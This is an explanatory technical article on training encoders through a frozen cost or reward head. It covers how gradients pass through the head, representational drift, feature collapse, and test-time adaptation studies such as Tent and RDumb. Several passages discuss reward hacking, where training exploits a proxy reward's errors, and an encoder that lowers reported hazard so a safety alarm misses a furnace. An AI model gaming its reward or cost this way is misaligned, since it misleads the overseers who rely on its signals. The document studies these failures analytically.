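# Encoders Trained Through a Frozen Cost or Reward Head

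## What does it mean to train an encoder through a frozen cost head?

Training an encoder through a frozen cost head means keeping the head's parameters fixed and adjusting the encoder with a training signal that passes back through the head. The encoder is a trainable network that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into features, a vector of numbers that later modules use in place of the raw image. This vector is also called the latent state. The head is a module that takes these features as input. Some heads output a class, such as "pallet" or "person". Others output a reward, which the system should raise, or a cost, which it should lower; a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

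The head computes the cost from features that the encoder produces. The cost can therefore fall either because the world has improved or because the encoder has changed how it represents a world that has not improved.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a thermal camera. Its encoder outputs several features, and one of them, the hazard feature, rises as the robot nears something hot. The designers add a cost head that multiplies this feature by three, and they freeze the multiplier so that later training can't weaken the penalty for heat.

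### Why freezing the head does not stop the gradient

Training a network means adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to lower a loss, a number that scores the network's output. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the slopes, starts at the loss and works back through the modules, multiplying the local slopes together according to the chain rule.

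A simplified version of the robot's encoder has one weight, w, and computes the hazard feature h = w × x, where x is the heat reading. The cost is C = 3 × h. With w = 1 and x = 2, the hazard feature is 2 and the cost is 6. The cost changes by 3 for each unit of h, and h changes by 2 for each unit of w, so the slope of the cost with respect to w is 3 × 2 = 6.

The 3 in that product is the head's weight. When the head is frozen, training never changes the 3, but the 3 stays in the chain, so the slope for w is the same as it would be if the head were trainable.

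PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, works this way. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) describes frozen parameters as those that don't compute gradients, and states that an operation's output requires gradients if even one of its inputs does. The robot's features depend on trainable encoder weights, so the cost requires gradients whether or not the head is frozen. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False* adds that a user could freeze every model in a chain and still get valid gradients for the input.

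Part of the confusion probably comes from the more familiar use of freezing. In PyTorch's example, the body of an image classifier stays frozen while a new last layer learns ten new classes. The frozen layers come first, so the features they produce don't change. A frozen cost head comes at the end, and everything that feeds into it can still change. Blocking the gradient requires a separate operation, the stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged but passes no gradient back.

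### Labelled loss, score loss and reward

Designers can use a frozen head's output in training in three ways, which affect the encoder's features very differently.

With a labelled loss, training compares the head's output with a recorded answer. Suppose the robot drove past a heater, the head output a cost of 6, and a later inspection put the true cost of the episode at 9. If the loss is the squared error, (C − 9)², its slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 6 = −36, and a step of size 0.01 raises w from 1 to 1.36. The hazard feature rises to 2.72 and the head's output to 8.16, which is closer to 9. A recorded cost of 3 would have lowered w, and a recorded cost of 6 would have left it unchanged. In each case the gradient is computed through the frozen head, and its sign depends on the recorded cost.

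Training an encoder through a frozen model is a common and productive technique. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) trains a vision encoder through a language model whose weights never change. The encoder turns an image into a short sequence of vectors, which the language model takes as a prefix to the text, and training raises the probability that the frozen model assigns to the image's actual caption. Gradients pass through the language model to each prefix vector and then into the encoder. The language model was kept frozen because updating it as well hurt generalization, since there is far less captioned-image data than plain text. The captions keep the encoder's features tied to the content of each image, because the language model would predict the captions badly if every image produced the same prefix.

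A score loss is the head's own output, C, which training pushes down without comparing it to a recorded answer. For the robot, the slope is 6, so a step size of 0.01 lowers w from 1 to 0.94 and the cost from 6 to 5.64. The heater has not moved, and the heat reading is still 2. The step would have been the same if the starting cost of 6 had been too low, because nothing in the loss depends on how dangerous the heater is.

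The remaining option is to use the score only as a number that rewards actions. The robot tries something, the head scores the result, and the training algorithm makes well-scored actions more likely. In the policy-gradient method known as REINFORCE, the update for an action a taken in a situation s is

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing that action, R is the reward it earned, b is a baseline for comparison, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights of the action-choosing network. R enters as a plain multiplier. Nobody differentiates the head, and the update would be identical if R had come from a thermometer or a human judge. If the robot backs away from the heater and the heat reading drops to 0.5, the cost drops to 1.5, and this time the robot really is farther from the heat.

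Language-model developers often use reward models this way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a proxy reward stands in for a true reward that the developers cannot access, and REINFORCE-style updates raise the proxy. Training can still find responses that exploit the proxy's errors, but the model has to produce such a response before training can reinforce it.

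Practitioners treat differentiating through a reward model and only using its scores as separate methods. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, lists policy-gradient learning and "direct reward backpropagation" as distinct families. Backpropagation is attractive because it is efficient. *RRPO* (2025), on emotional speech synthesis, builds on a method that differentiates through the reward model to compute the direction and size of the best change, which policy-gradient methods have to estimate. The paper warns that this precise gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model and can quickly lead training to a degenerate solution. In both cases, training changes a generator, which makes the images or speech that the reward model scores. An encoder only describes something that already exists, so it can lower a cost without altering anything outside the system.

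The score loss applied to an encoder is the main subject here. The labelled loss and the reward matter mostly as comparisons and possible remedies.

### A design with an immutable cost

All the parts of this arrangement appear together in LeCun's (2022) position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which sketches an agent whose behaviour comes from built-in objectives.

A perception module, an encoder in the sense used above, estimates the state of the world from sensor signals. A world model predicts future states from the current state and a proposed series of actions. An actor proposes the actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The cost module takes a perceived or predicted state and outputs one number that measures the agent's "discomfort". LeCun calls this number the energy.

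The cost module consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which computes the discomfort of the current state, and a trainable critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The critic learns from stored pairs of past states and subsequent costs, so its loss uses labels. For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic cost terms for conditions such as force overloads, low energy reserves and dangerous thermal environments, so the warehouse robot's hazard head is close to one of his examples. He says that neither learning nor outside intervention should be able to modify the intrinsic cost, to prevent behavioural collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

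The cost module is frozen, but the perception module that supplies its input is not. Because the cost is differentiable, LeCun writes, "the gradient of the energy can be back-propagated through the other modules". He names the world model, the actor and perception in particular, and says the purposes are planning, reasoning and learning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), published four months earlier, lists the same purposes.

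An agent can plan with the cost's gradient without changing any weights in its encoder. The gradient runs back through the world model to the proposed actions, and the actor revises them until the predicted cost is low. Learning by gradient does change weights, and if those weights are in the perception module and the loss is the energy itself, the encoder is trained with a score loss.

LeCun's 2022 design permits a cost gradient into perception and names learning as one of its uses, but the paper never sets out a procedure in which the cost trains perception. In the procedures it does describe, the encoders learn by predicting one part of the input's representation from another, with extra terms that stop the features from collapsing to a constant, and a fast policy module learns by copying actions found by slower planning. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based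 Models*, likewise expect this sort of prediction to be the primary way of training the world model. Whether a builder should use the cost gradient to train perception depends on the whole agent, and answering that requires evidence from other systems first.

The channel deserves attention because, as LeCun notes, the physical world is not differentiable, so no gradient can travel from the cost back through perception and the world to the action that caused the observation. In the warehouse robot, the gradient of the cost passes through the head to the encoder and stops there. The heater, the robot's position and the camera's angle also helped determine the cost of the present observation, but the gradient can adjust only the encoder. To affect actions, the gradient has to go through the world model's predictions instead.

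### Drift with and without a direction

Features can also change under a fixed head for reasons unrelated to the head. Suppose the robot's makers keep training the encoder for another task, such as reading shelf labels. The features shift, but the cost head still multiplies the same slot of the vector by three, even though that slot no longer holds quite what it did before.

Such shifts are possible because a network can usually do the same job with many different internal codes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for two-layer linear networks with features h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the features to Qh. A cost head fitted to the old features and then frozen gets no compensating Q⁻¹. Even the most constrained solutions in the analysis,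 those with the smallest weights, fix the features only up to a rotation or reflection, and a rotation is enough to move heat out of the slot that the head reads.

Researchers call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses the term only for lasting changes in a network's representation of a task that leave its performance on the task unchanged. Here, "drift" more broadly means any change in what the features mean while the head that reads them stays the same.

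Ordinary drift is undirected with respect to the frozen head, but it need not be random. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on sequences of tasks and found that the amount of drift depended on the mechanism protecting old knowledge. Later stages of visual processing drifted the most, while the coarse grouping of classes persisted. Holding an old representation in place suppressed the drift but made the next tasks harder to learn. None of these mechanisms has a term for a cost head's output, so they don't systematically favour features to which the head assigns a low cost.

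A score loss favours errors that lower the cost because of the form of its gradient. Undirected drift can make the robot's cost too high or too low, and an engineer will soon notice if a high cost makes the robot halt in a cool aisle. When the cost head's own gradient causes the drift, the errors lean towards low cost. The cost readout, which an engineer would check first, then shows lower cost as the hazard feature becomes less accurate.

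The two kinds of drift can also differ in whether the information survives. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes, or simple linear decoders, to the internal activations of language models. When a model went on training, its old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases tested, so the information was still there. Dingeto also trained activations to move towards their own reconstruction, an objective with no external target. Freshly fitted probes then lost accuracy too, so the information itself had been lost, although the model predicted text as well as before. This objective resembles training through a frozen cost head only in lacking an external target. Still, recalibrating the robot's head would repair drift that preserves the information, but it could not help an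 encoder that had stopped registering heat.

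## Why is the drift selected, and where does it end?

A score loss lowers the cost by changing the features, and the chain rule gives the direction and size of that change. The encoder f maps an observation x to features h = f(x), which the head maps to a cost C(h). The head's gradient, g, lists how fast the cost rises with each feature. The encoder's Jacobian, J, lists how fast each feature rises with each weight, with one row per feature and one column per weight. The slope of the cost with respect to the weights is Jᵀg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

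For a small step size η, gradient descent changes the weights, the features and the cost of that observation by approximately

Δw = −η Jᵀg

Δh = J Δw = −η J Jᵀg

ΔC = g · Δh = −η ‖Jᵀg‖²

‖Jᵀg‖² is a squared length and can't be negative, so the cost falls unless its slope is already zero. In the simplified warehouse robot, J is 2 and g is 3, so a step size of 0.01 lowers the cost by 0.01 × 36 = 0.36, as before.

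A labelled loss, (C − y)² where y is the recorded cost, multiplies each line by 2(C − y), which changes sign when the head's error does. A score loss multiplies each line by the constant 1 instead.

All observations pass through the same weights, so a training step on one observation also changes how the others are encoded. Suppose the robot trains only in a cool aisle, where the heat reading is 0.5. The slope is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a step lowers w by 0.015, which reduces the aisle's cost by 0.0225. The cost the robot would report beside the heater falls by 0.09, four times as much, although no heater appeared in training.

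### Random steps and gradient steps

Undirected drift changes the cost much less than gradient steps do. Suppose a head reads 100 features and its cost is linear, with a gradient of length 1. A gradient step that moves the features a distance of 1 lowers the cost by 1. A random step of the same length changes the cost by 0 on average, because a rise is as likely as a fall. The random step is spread over 100 perpendicular directions and only one of them affects the cost, so the change has a variance of 1/100 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

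The gap widens with more steps. Over 100 steps, the gradient lowers the cost by 100, while independent random steps increase the standard deviation only by a factor of √100, to 1.

The same geometry explains why classifiers tolerate random noise better than deliberate attacks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares the smallest input change that flips a fixed classifier's answer with the amount of random noise it can tolerate. For linear classifiers with d inputs, the tolerable noise is larger by a factor proportional to √d. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) cites a proof of the same scaling for more general classifiers, so curvature doesn't remove the gap. A cost head takes features as its inputs, so the encoder's updates act on it as an attack does on a classifier.

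The figure of −1 assumes that the encoder can move its features equally easily in every direction. In general, the features move along −JJᵀg, which may differ in direction from −g if the weights have little influence on some features. A step of length 1 then lowers the cost by less than 1, but to first order never raises it.

Ordinary drift resembles a random walk, at least in a simple network. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a linear network that goes on training after it has learned its task. Each update uses only a small sample of data, so the gradient is noisy. This noise caused limited fluctuations away from the set of best solutions and diffusion along it, where all solutions are equally good. The features of frequently presented stimuli drifted more slowly, which suggests that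 a robot's features for rare heaters would drift faster than those for common shelves. Neither would drift in a preferred direction until a score loss introduced one.

### Where training ends without an anchor

The end point depends on the shape of the head. Suppose C has a single lowest point, h*, and the loss has no other term. The average cost is then lowest only when the encoder maps every observation to h*. A sufficiently flexible encoder can do this by ignoring its input, and its features then contain no information about the world.

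The robot's head, 3h, has no minimum. Each step beside the heater lowers w by 0.06, and w drops below zero at the seventeenth step. After 34 steps, w is −1.04. The heater, which has a reading of 2, now has a cost of −6.24, and an object twice as hot has a cost of −12.48. Hotter objects now get lower hazard values, so a robot that planned with this cost would drive towards the hottest object it could find. If the encoder clips negative hazard values to zero, training stops once w turns negative, and every object then has a hazard of zero.

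Some heads give the same lowest score to many different vectors. If a head's output depends only on the hazard feature, the score loss doesn't directly push the encoder to erase shelf labels or distances, but it doesn't protect them either.

Researchers met this end point earlier in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator that turns random noise into images is trained against a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image is real. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best generator against any fixed discriminator produces only the image to which the discriminator gives the highest probability. Each generator update in ordinary GAN training is therefore "a partial collapse" towards that image.

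In a GAN, the discriminator then learns to give that image a low probability, and the generator moves on. Metz and colleagues observed this on data with eight clusters arranged in a circle. The ordinary generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. When they made the generator's gradient account for the discriminator's next ten updates, the generator soon covered all eight. With a small discriminator and a harder dataset containing 1,000 digit combinations, the same change raised the number of combinations generated from about 31 to about 327.

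A frozen head never updates in response to changes in the encoder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise explains that image generators learn to exploit a reward model's quirks because they keep updating while the reward model stays fixed. The harm can be greater for an encoder than for a GAN's generator, because an encoder can lose input information that may be needed later, whereas the generator's input is noise that nobody needs to recover.

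The closest precedent for an encoder comes from anomaly detection. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train an encoder on normal examples so that their features lie close to a fixed point c. At test time, a large distance from c marks an anomaly. The cost ‖h − c‖² is a frozen head whose only minimum is at c.

Ruff and colleagues prove that one bias term in a hidden layer is enough for total collapse. A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. If the layer's other weights are zero, its output depends only on the bias. The bias and the later weights can then be chosen so that the network maps every input to c, where the cost is zero. Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all biases from their networks and placed c away from the output of a network with all-zero weights.

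### What an anchor loss changes

A builder would normally train the encoder on something besides the cost. An anchor loss, A(h), might measure how well a decoder network can reconstruct the camera image from the features. Let h₀ be the features at which the anchor loss is lowest, and suppose that they are accurate. Near that point a smooth loss is shaped like a bowl:

A(h) ≈ A(h₀) + ½ (h − h₀)ᵀ H (h − h₀)

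Here H is the curvature, which says how steeply the anchor loss rises in each direction. Training now minimises A + λC, where λ is the weight on the cost. At the new minimum the two slopes cancel, so H(h − h₀) + λg = 0, and the features have shifted by

h − h₀ = −λ H⁻¹ g

This shift lowers the reported cost by λ gᵀH⁻¹g and raises the anchor loss by ½ λ² gᵀH⁻¹g. Halving λ therefore halves the reduction in cost but divides the increase in anchor loss by four.

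The anchor loss is flat at its minimum, so moving the features slightly barely increases it, while the cost already slopes there. Any positive λ therefore shifts the features at least a little, unless the head's gradient happens to be zero at h₀. Only setting λ to zero or putting a stop-gradient before the head removes the cost's effect on the features entirely.

For a hazard feature with g = 1 and λ = 0.1, if the curvature is 1, the reported hazard falls by 0.1 and the anchor loss rises by 0.005. If the curvature is 0.01, the reported hazard falls by 10 and the anchor loss rises by 0.5. In both cases, the anchor loss rises by only 0.05 for each unit the reported hazard falls.

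Drift concentrates where the anchor constrains the features least. Suppose the head adds two features, one with each of these curvatures. The strongly anchored feature falls by 0.1 and the weakly anchored one by 10, so about 99% of the fall in cost comes from the weakly anchored feature.

A safety alarm can fail as a result. Suppose the robot stops whenever its reported hazard reaches 5, and it approaches a furnace whose true hazard is 8. With a curvature of 1, the encoder reports 7.9 and the robot stops. The alarm misses only hazards between 5 and 5.1. With a curvature of 0.01, the encoder reports −2 and the robot keeps driving. The alarm would then miss every hazard from 5 up to 15.

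An engineer who knew about the shift could lower the threshold by 10, because every reading has moved by the same amount. This fails if the curvature differs between observations. Suppose the curvature is 1 for cool shelves and 0.01 for furnaces. A shelf with a true hazard of 1 then reads 0.9, while the furnace reads −2, so no threshold will make the robot stop for the furnace and pass the shelf.

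*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), an economics paper, models the same trade-off in people. Its agents enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so a little optimism brings a first-order gain in happiness and only a second-order loss from worse decisions. Their beliefs are least rational where errors do little harm.

A similar pattern appears in language-model training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured how far a model moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. The paper explains that, for small changes, the divergence grows at second order while reward grows at first order, because the original model was not at a maximum of the reward. In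 the bowl above, the gain in cost is likewise proportional to the square root of the rise in the anchor loss. Training in that paper used only the reward's numerical value, so the relation comes from the shapes of the reward and the divergence and doesn't require a gradient through the reward model.

The bowl is a local approximation, and a shift of 10 may well go beyond the region where it holds. Farther out, the result depends on how wrong the head can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when a model trains on a flawed reward, a KL penalty guarantees good outcomes if the reward's errors are independent and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. The penalty does not solve the problem if the errors are heavy-tailed. An encoder with a learned cost head faces a comparable risk if the head assigns an absurdly low cost to some unusual vector that the anchor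 loss barely penalises.

### Where real anchors are weak

Reconstruction is a common anchor, but it protects small objects poorly. Suppose the robot's thermal image has 10,000 pixels and a distant heater covers nine of them. If the features lose the heater and each of the nine pixels is wrong by 1, the mean squared error rises by 0.0009. An error of 0.03 in every pixel, perhaps from a slightly wrong background temperature, would raise it by the same amount. With λ = 0.1, erasing a cost of 6 lowers the total loss by 0.6, more than 600 times the rise in reconstruction error.

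*Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) points out that when a loss gives all pixels equal weight, neglecting a small but important part of the state barely increases the loss. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested the consequences for robot control by building five simulated tasks in which the objects that matter are smaller, such as a target at a third of its usual size and a ball at a twelfth. They trained their world model without image reconstruction, by matching its latent state to the output of its image encoder while keeping the features uncorrelated with one another. It performed about as well on standard tasks as DreamerV3, a leading world model that does reconstruct images, and much better on the tasks with shrunken objects.

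Those experiments don't train the encoder on a score loss, so they show where the weak spot is, but not that the encoder drifts into it. They also show that other anchors have weak spots. Many methods keep the features from collapsing by training on randomly shifted copies of each image, but when Morihira and colleagues added such shifts to their method, performance on the shrunken tasks dropped significantly.

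A trainable decoder creates a different gap, which remains even when reconstruction is perfect. The encoder can halve the hazard feature while the decoder learns to double it again. The reconstructed image stays the same, but the frozen cost head can't adjust, so its cost output is halved. Braun and colleagues described this freedom to switch between equivalent internal codes. The anchor loss is constant along this route, so even a tiny λ can sustain the drift. The heat information survives, so recalibrating the head would still work.

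An anchor can also weaken as training proceeds. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators trained to maximize a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. At the optimum, each image's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two images were originally equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward image becomes about 1.1 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward image.

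Liu and colleagues add that the penalty acts only on images that the model currently generates. Once the model stops producing some kind of low-reward image, nothing pushes it to start again, and training moves it towards regions that the original model hardly covers and where the penalty is weak. An encoder's anchor has an advantage here because the observations come from outside the model. If heaters stay in the training data, they keep contributing to the anchor loss, even if only slightly.

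### Degenerate forms and what limits them

The features can degenerate in several ways, depending on the head, the anchor and the encoder.

| Form | What happens to the features | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant features | Every observation has the same vector | A head with a single lowest point and no anchor |
| Inflated norm | The vectors grow longer without limit | A head whose output keeps falling as the features grow |
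| Alignment with the head's downhill direction | Vectors for different observations come to point the same way | A linear head, especially if the vectors have a fixed length |
| Features outside the fitted range | The vectors take values absent from the data used to fit the head | A learned head with accidentally low outputs in unfamiliar places |
| Loss of only the costly distinction | Heaters and cool shelves look alike, and everything else survives | An anchor that is weak for the thing the head penalises |

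Several of these can occur in one training run. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this in classifiers trained to be more certain of their own predictions. The classifiers increase the norm of their outputs and favour one dominant class until they give the same answer to every input.

Bounded outputs stop the norm from growing, but they often just change the form of the failure. If all feature vectors must have length 1 and the head is linear, the cost is lowest at the one vector that points directly against the head's gradient. Training then pushes the features of every observation toward that vector, and a flexible encoder ends up producing constant features. Squashing each unit's output between two limits doesn't help either. Ruff and colleagues prove that if at least one of a unit's inputs always has the same sign, training can push the unit against its limit for every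 observation. The unit then acts as a bias, which is enough for collapse.

Bounds can keep each feature within the range covered by the head designers' data, although a combination of permitted values may still fall outside that data. The risk is greatest at extreme scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* split its human comparisons in half and fitted a separate preference model to each half to score responses. It then trained language models against one preference model and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the second preference model giving the lower score. The paper attributes this weakness to a lack of data at high scores. Similarly, a score loss pushes features towards the low-cost extreme of a cost head, where its designers probably had few examples.

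Shared weights limit how selectively an encoder can change. The simplified robot has a single weight, so the heater's hazard can't fall unless the shelf's falls in proportion, and the heater's stays higher until w reaches zero. In a larger encoder, some weights are also used to read labels or navigate, and training will counter changes to them that harm those tasks. This preserves heat information only if those tasks need it. Shared weights also spread errors, as in the cool aisle, where training lowered the cost of a heater the robot had not seen.

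Limited capacity can slow or prevent collapse. Metz and colleagues note that a generator moves towards the point the discriminator scores highest only as far as its "parametric family and update step permits". The anomaly detectors of Ruff and colleagues are an example. Their encoders had no biases and stayed informative enough to tell one handwritten digit from the other nine. Average scores ranged from 88.5% to 99.7% depending on the digit, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. On small colour photographs, the range was only 50.8% to 75.9%. The encoders also started from weights that had learned to reconstruct images, so the lack of biases doesn't fully explain why they stayed informative.

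The restriction has to be the right one, because a constant is among the easiest functions for a network to learn. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that trained only the scales and shifts in a classifier's normalisation layers. On long streams of images, the adapted classifier was still less accurate than the untouched model.

Tight capacity can even make an encoder more likely to drop a single distinction that raises the cost. Such an encoder reduces its reconstruction error most by describing large backgrounds, which Morihira and colleagues identify as the reason reconstruction neglects small, task-critical objects. A score loss also favors dropping the heater, since doing so both frees capacity and lowers the cost. The robot would still rebuild its camera images well, read its labels and avoid the walls, so an engineer would find the fault only by testing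 it on heaters.

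## What happens when features are trained to make a frozen classifier more certain?

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled data it receives in use, and it has produced the longest experiments on what a score loss does to features. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photographs is less accurate on foggy or noisy ones. The method has no labels for the new images, so it adjusts the layers that produce the features to make the classifier more certain of its answers. The final layer, which turns features into class probabilities, usually keeps its weights. That layer and a fixed formula for uncertainty form a frozen cost head. The experimenters have the true labels but don't train on them, so they can see when the cost keeps falling but accuracy stops improving.

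### Uncertainty as a cost

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose the warehouse robot's classifier decides whether an image shows a person or a pallet. If it gives each a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value. At 90% for one class it is 0.33, and at 99% it is 0.06. Entropy doesn't depend on the true label, so an image of a person has the same low entropy whether the classifier gives 99% to "pallet" or to "person".

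A two-class classifier computes the probability p of one class from a logit z, using p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p). Minimizing entropy by gradient descent therefore raises positive logits and lowers negative ones, pushing each prediction towards the class that is already more likely. The slope also shrinks as a prediction nears certainty, and *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that this happens even when the prediction is wrong.

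Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) had a reasonable case for this loss in *Tent*, because confident predictions are more often correct and heavier corruption raises entropy. Their method, also called Tent, changes only the normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent recomputes the means and standard deviations on each batch of test images and trains the scales and shifts to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the final layer's weights don't change.

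Tent worked well in short runs. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, artificially corrupted photographs in ten classes, it cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%, compared with 17.3% from recomputing the normalization statistics alone. But on one hard change of data, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Wang and colleagues knew that making a single prediction more certain has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class. To prevent this, they relied on using the same scale and shift parameters for every image in a batch. Longer runs showed that sharing parameters was not enough.

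### Runs of 7.5 million images

For *RDumb* (2023), Press and colleagues built a longer test from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every image has two corruptions, such as blur and noise, and over a run one fades as the other grows. The team tuned the corruption strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, would score about 34% throughout the easy runs, 17% in the medium runs and 2% in the hard ones. A drop in accuracy during a run therefore can't be due to harder images. There were nine runs at each level, each with 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual benchmark. A model counted as collapsed when its accuracy fell below that of the same model without adaptation.

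| Method | What it does during the run | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | Recomputes means and standard deviations | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | Also trains scales and shifts to lower entropy | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| SLR | Uses a similar loss, rewards varied predictions, freezes the last layer | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
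| RDumb | Lowers a weighted entropy, returns to the original weights every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The method in the second row serves as a control, because Tent does everything it does and adds the entropy gradient. Tent's accuracy on the easy runs is 3.9%, compared with 42.6% for the control. Recomputing the statistics helped, so the entropy gradient caused the drop.

SLR (soft likelihood ratio) keeps the last layer frozen as an explicit safeguard, but it still fell below the unadapted model at all three levels. Its results on the easy runs varied widely, with a mean of 22.2% and a standard deviation of 18.4 points. Both SLR and Tent collapsed even though they leave the last layer's weights fixed. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because neither method trains those weights and the two also use different losses and optimisers.

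RDumb uses the loss from ETA, a method that skips very uncertain images and those whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. On each new corruption, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen, so RDumb's resets every 1,000 steps keep most of the gain. Without resets, ETA scored 41.4% on the easy runs and 1.1% on the medium ones.

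A penalty for moving away from the original weights was less dependable. EATA, which adds this penalty to ETA, scored higher than the unadapted ResNet-50 at every level. But with a different image model, a vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on the medium runs, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Increasing the penalty's strength by 50% lowered the score to 27.8%.

### Why accuracy can rise before it collapses

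Press and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a model with only two inputs. The data are 300,000 points in two clouds, one for each class. The model has a normalisation layer with a scale for each axis, followed by a linear classifier. Training on clean points sets the classifier's weights, and adaptation then changes only the two scales. The clouds lie along a diagonal, so both axes help distinguish the classes. Changing the ratio of the scales changes the direction along which the fixed classifier separates the points.

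The corruption turns the clouds slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the line between them. The entropy loss is low when points lie far from the classifier's boundary, whether they are there because the classes are well separated or because the noise has spread them out.

With moderate noise, the scales settle on a direction that separates the classes, and accuracy stays high. When the team raised the main noise setting from 4 to 25, the scales passed through a good direction and kept moving towards the noise. Accuracy rose and then fell, and the classifier ended up giving confident answers that had little to do with the class.

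The small model also predicted that the scales would keep growing. They did grow in a ResNet-50, but the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring the size of the weights would have revealed the problem too late.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv, LeCun and colleagues (2024) ran Tent for 50,000 steps on many corrupted datasets. In more than 98% of cases, the features gathered into tighter clusters, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. Accuracy depended on where the clusters lay. At first they stayed near the features of the original training images, and accuracy improved. Later they moved away, and the farther they moved, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). This is the drift described earlier, in which the features stay orderly but no longer lie where they did when the classifier was trained.

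### How one class takes over

More recent work traces collapse to an imbalance that exists before adaptation starts. In a well-trained classifier, an image's features point in nearly the same direction as the final layer's weights for its class. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* that the features of misclassified corrupted images lie much closer to the wrong class's weights than to the right one's, and that the gap widens as the corruption gets worse.

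If a model already assigns too many images to one class, training the features for certainty can move most or all of the other images into that class too. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, counted predictions before and after adaptation by entropy minimisation. On photographs with heavy artificial fog, the unadapted model classified 25.5% of images as "geyser", although only 0.2% showed geysers. After adaptation, it classified 99.3% as "geyser". A tumour classifier trained on one hospital's tissue images labelled 85% of another hospital's images normal, when about half were. After adaptation, it labelled all of them normal, missing every tumour, and was more certain than before.

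*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* uses a simple model of the feedback, in which one number, b, shifts every logit by the same amount. Suppose 80 pixels start with a logit of −1, meaning background, and 20 start with +1, meaning foreground. Each background pixel pushes b down as hard as each foreground pixel pushes it up, and there are more background pixels, so b falls. When b reaches −1, the foreground pixels have a logit of zero. Any further decrease turns them into background, and then all 100 pixels push b down.

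The outcome also depends on how confident the predictions are at the start. With initial logits of −3 and +3, the same 80 to 20 majority moves b only to about −1.3. At that point, the gradient from the foreground pixels, which are now less certain, balances the gradient from the more numerous but nearly certain background pixels, so the minority is still classified as foreground. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* likewise warns that imbalance doesn't guarantee collapse, because pixels also differ in how strongly they respond to an update.

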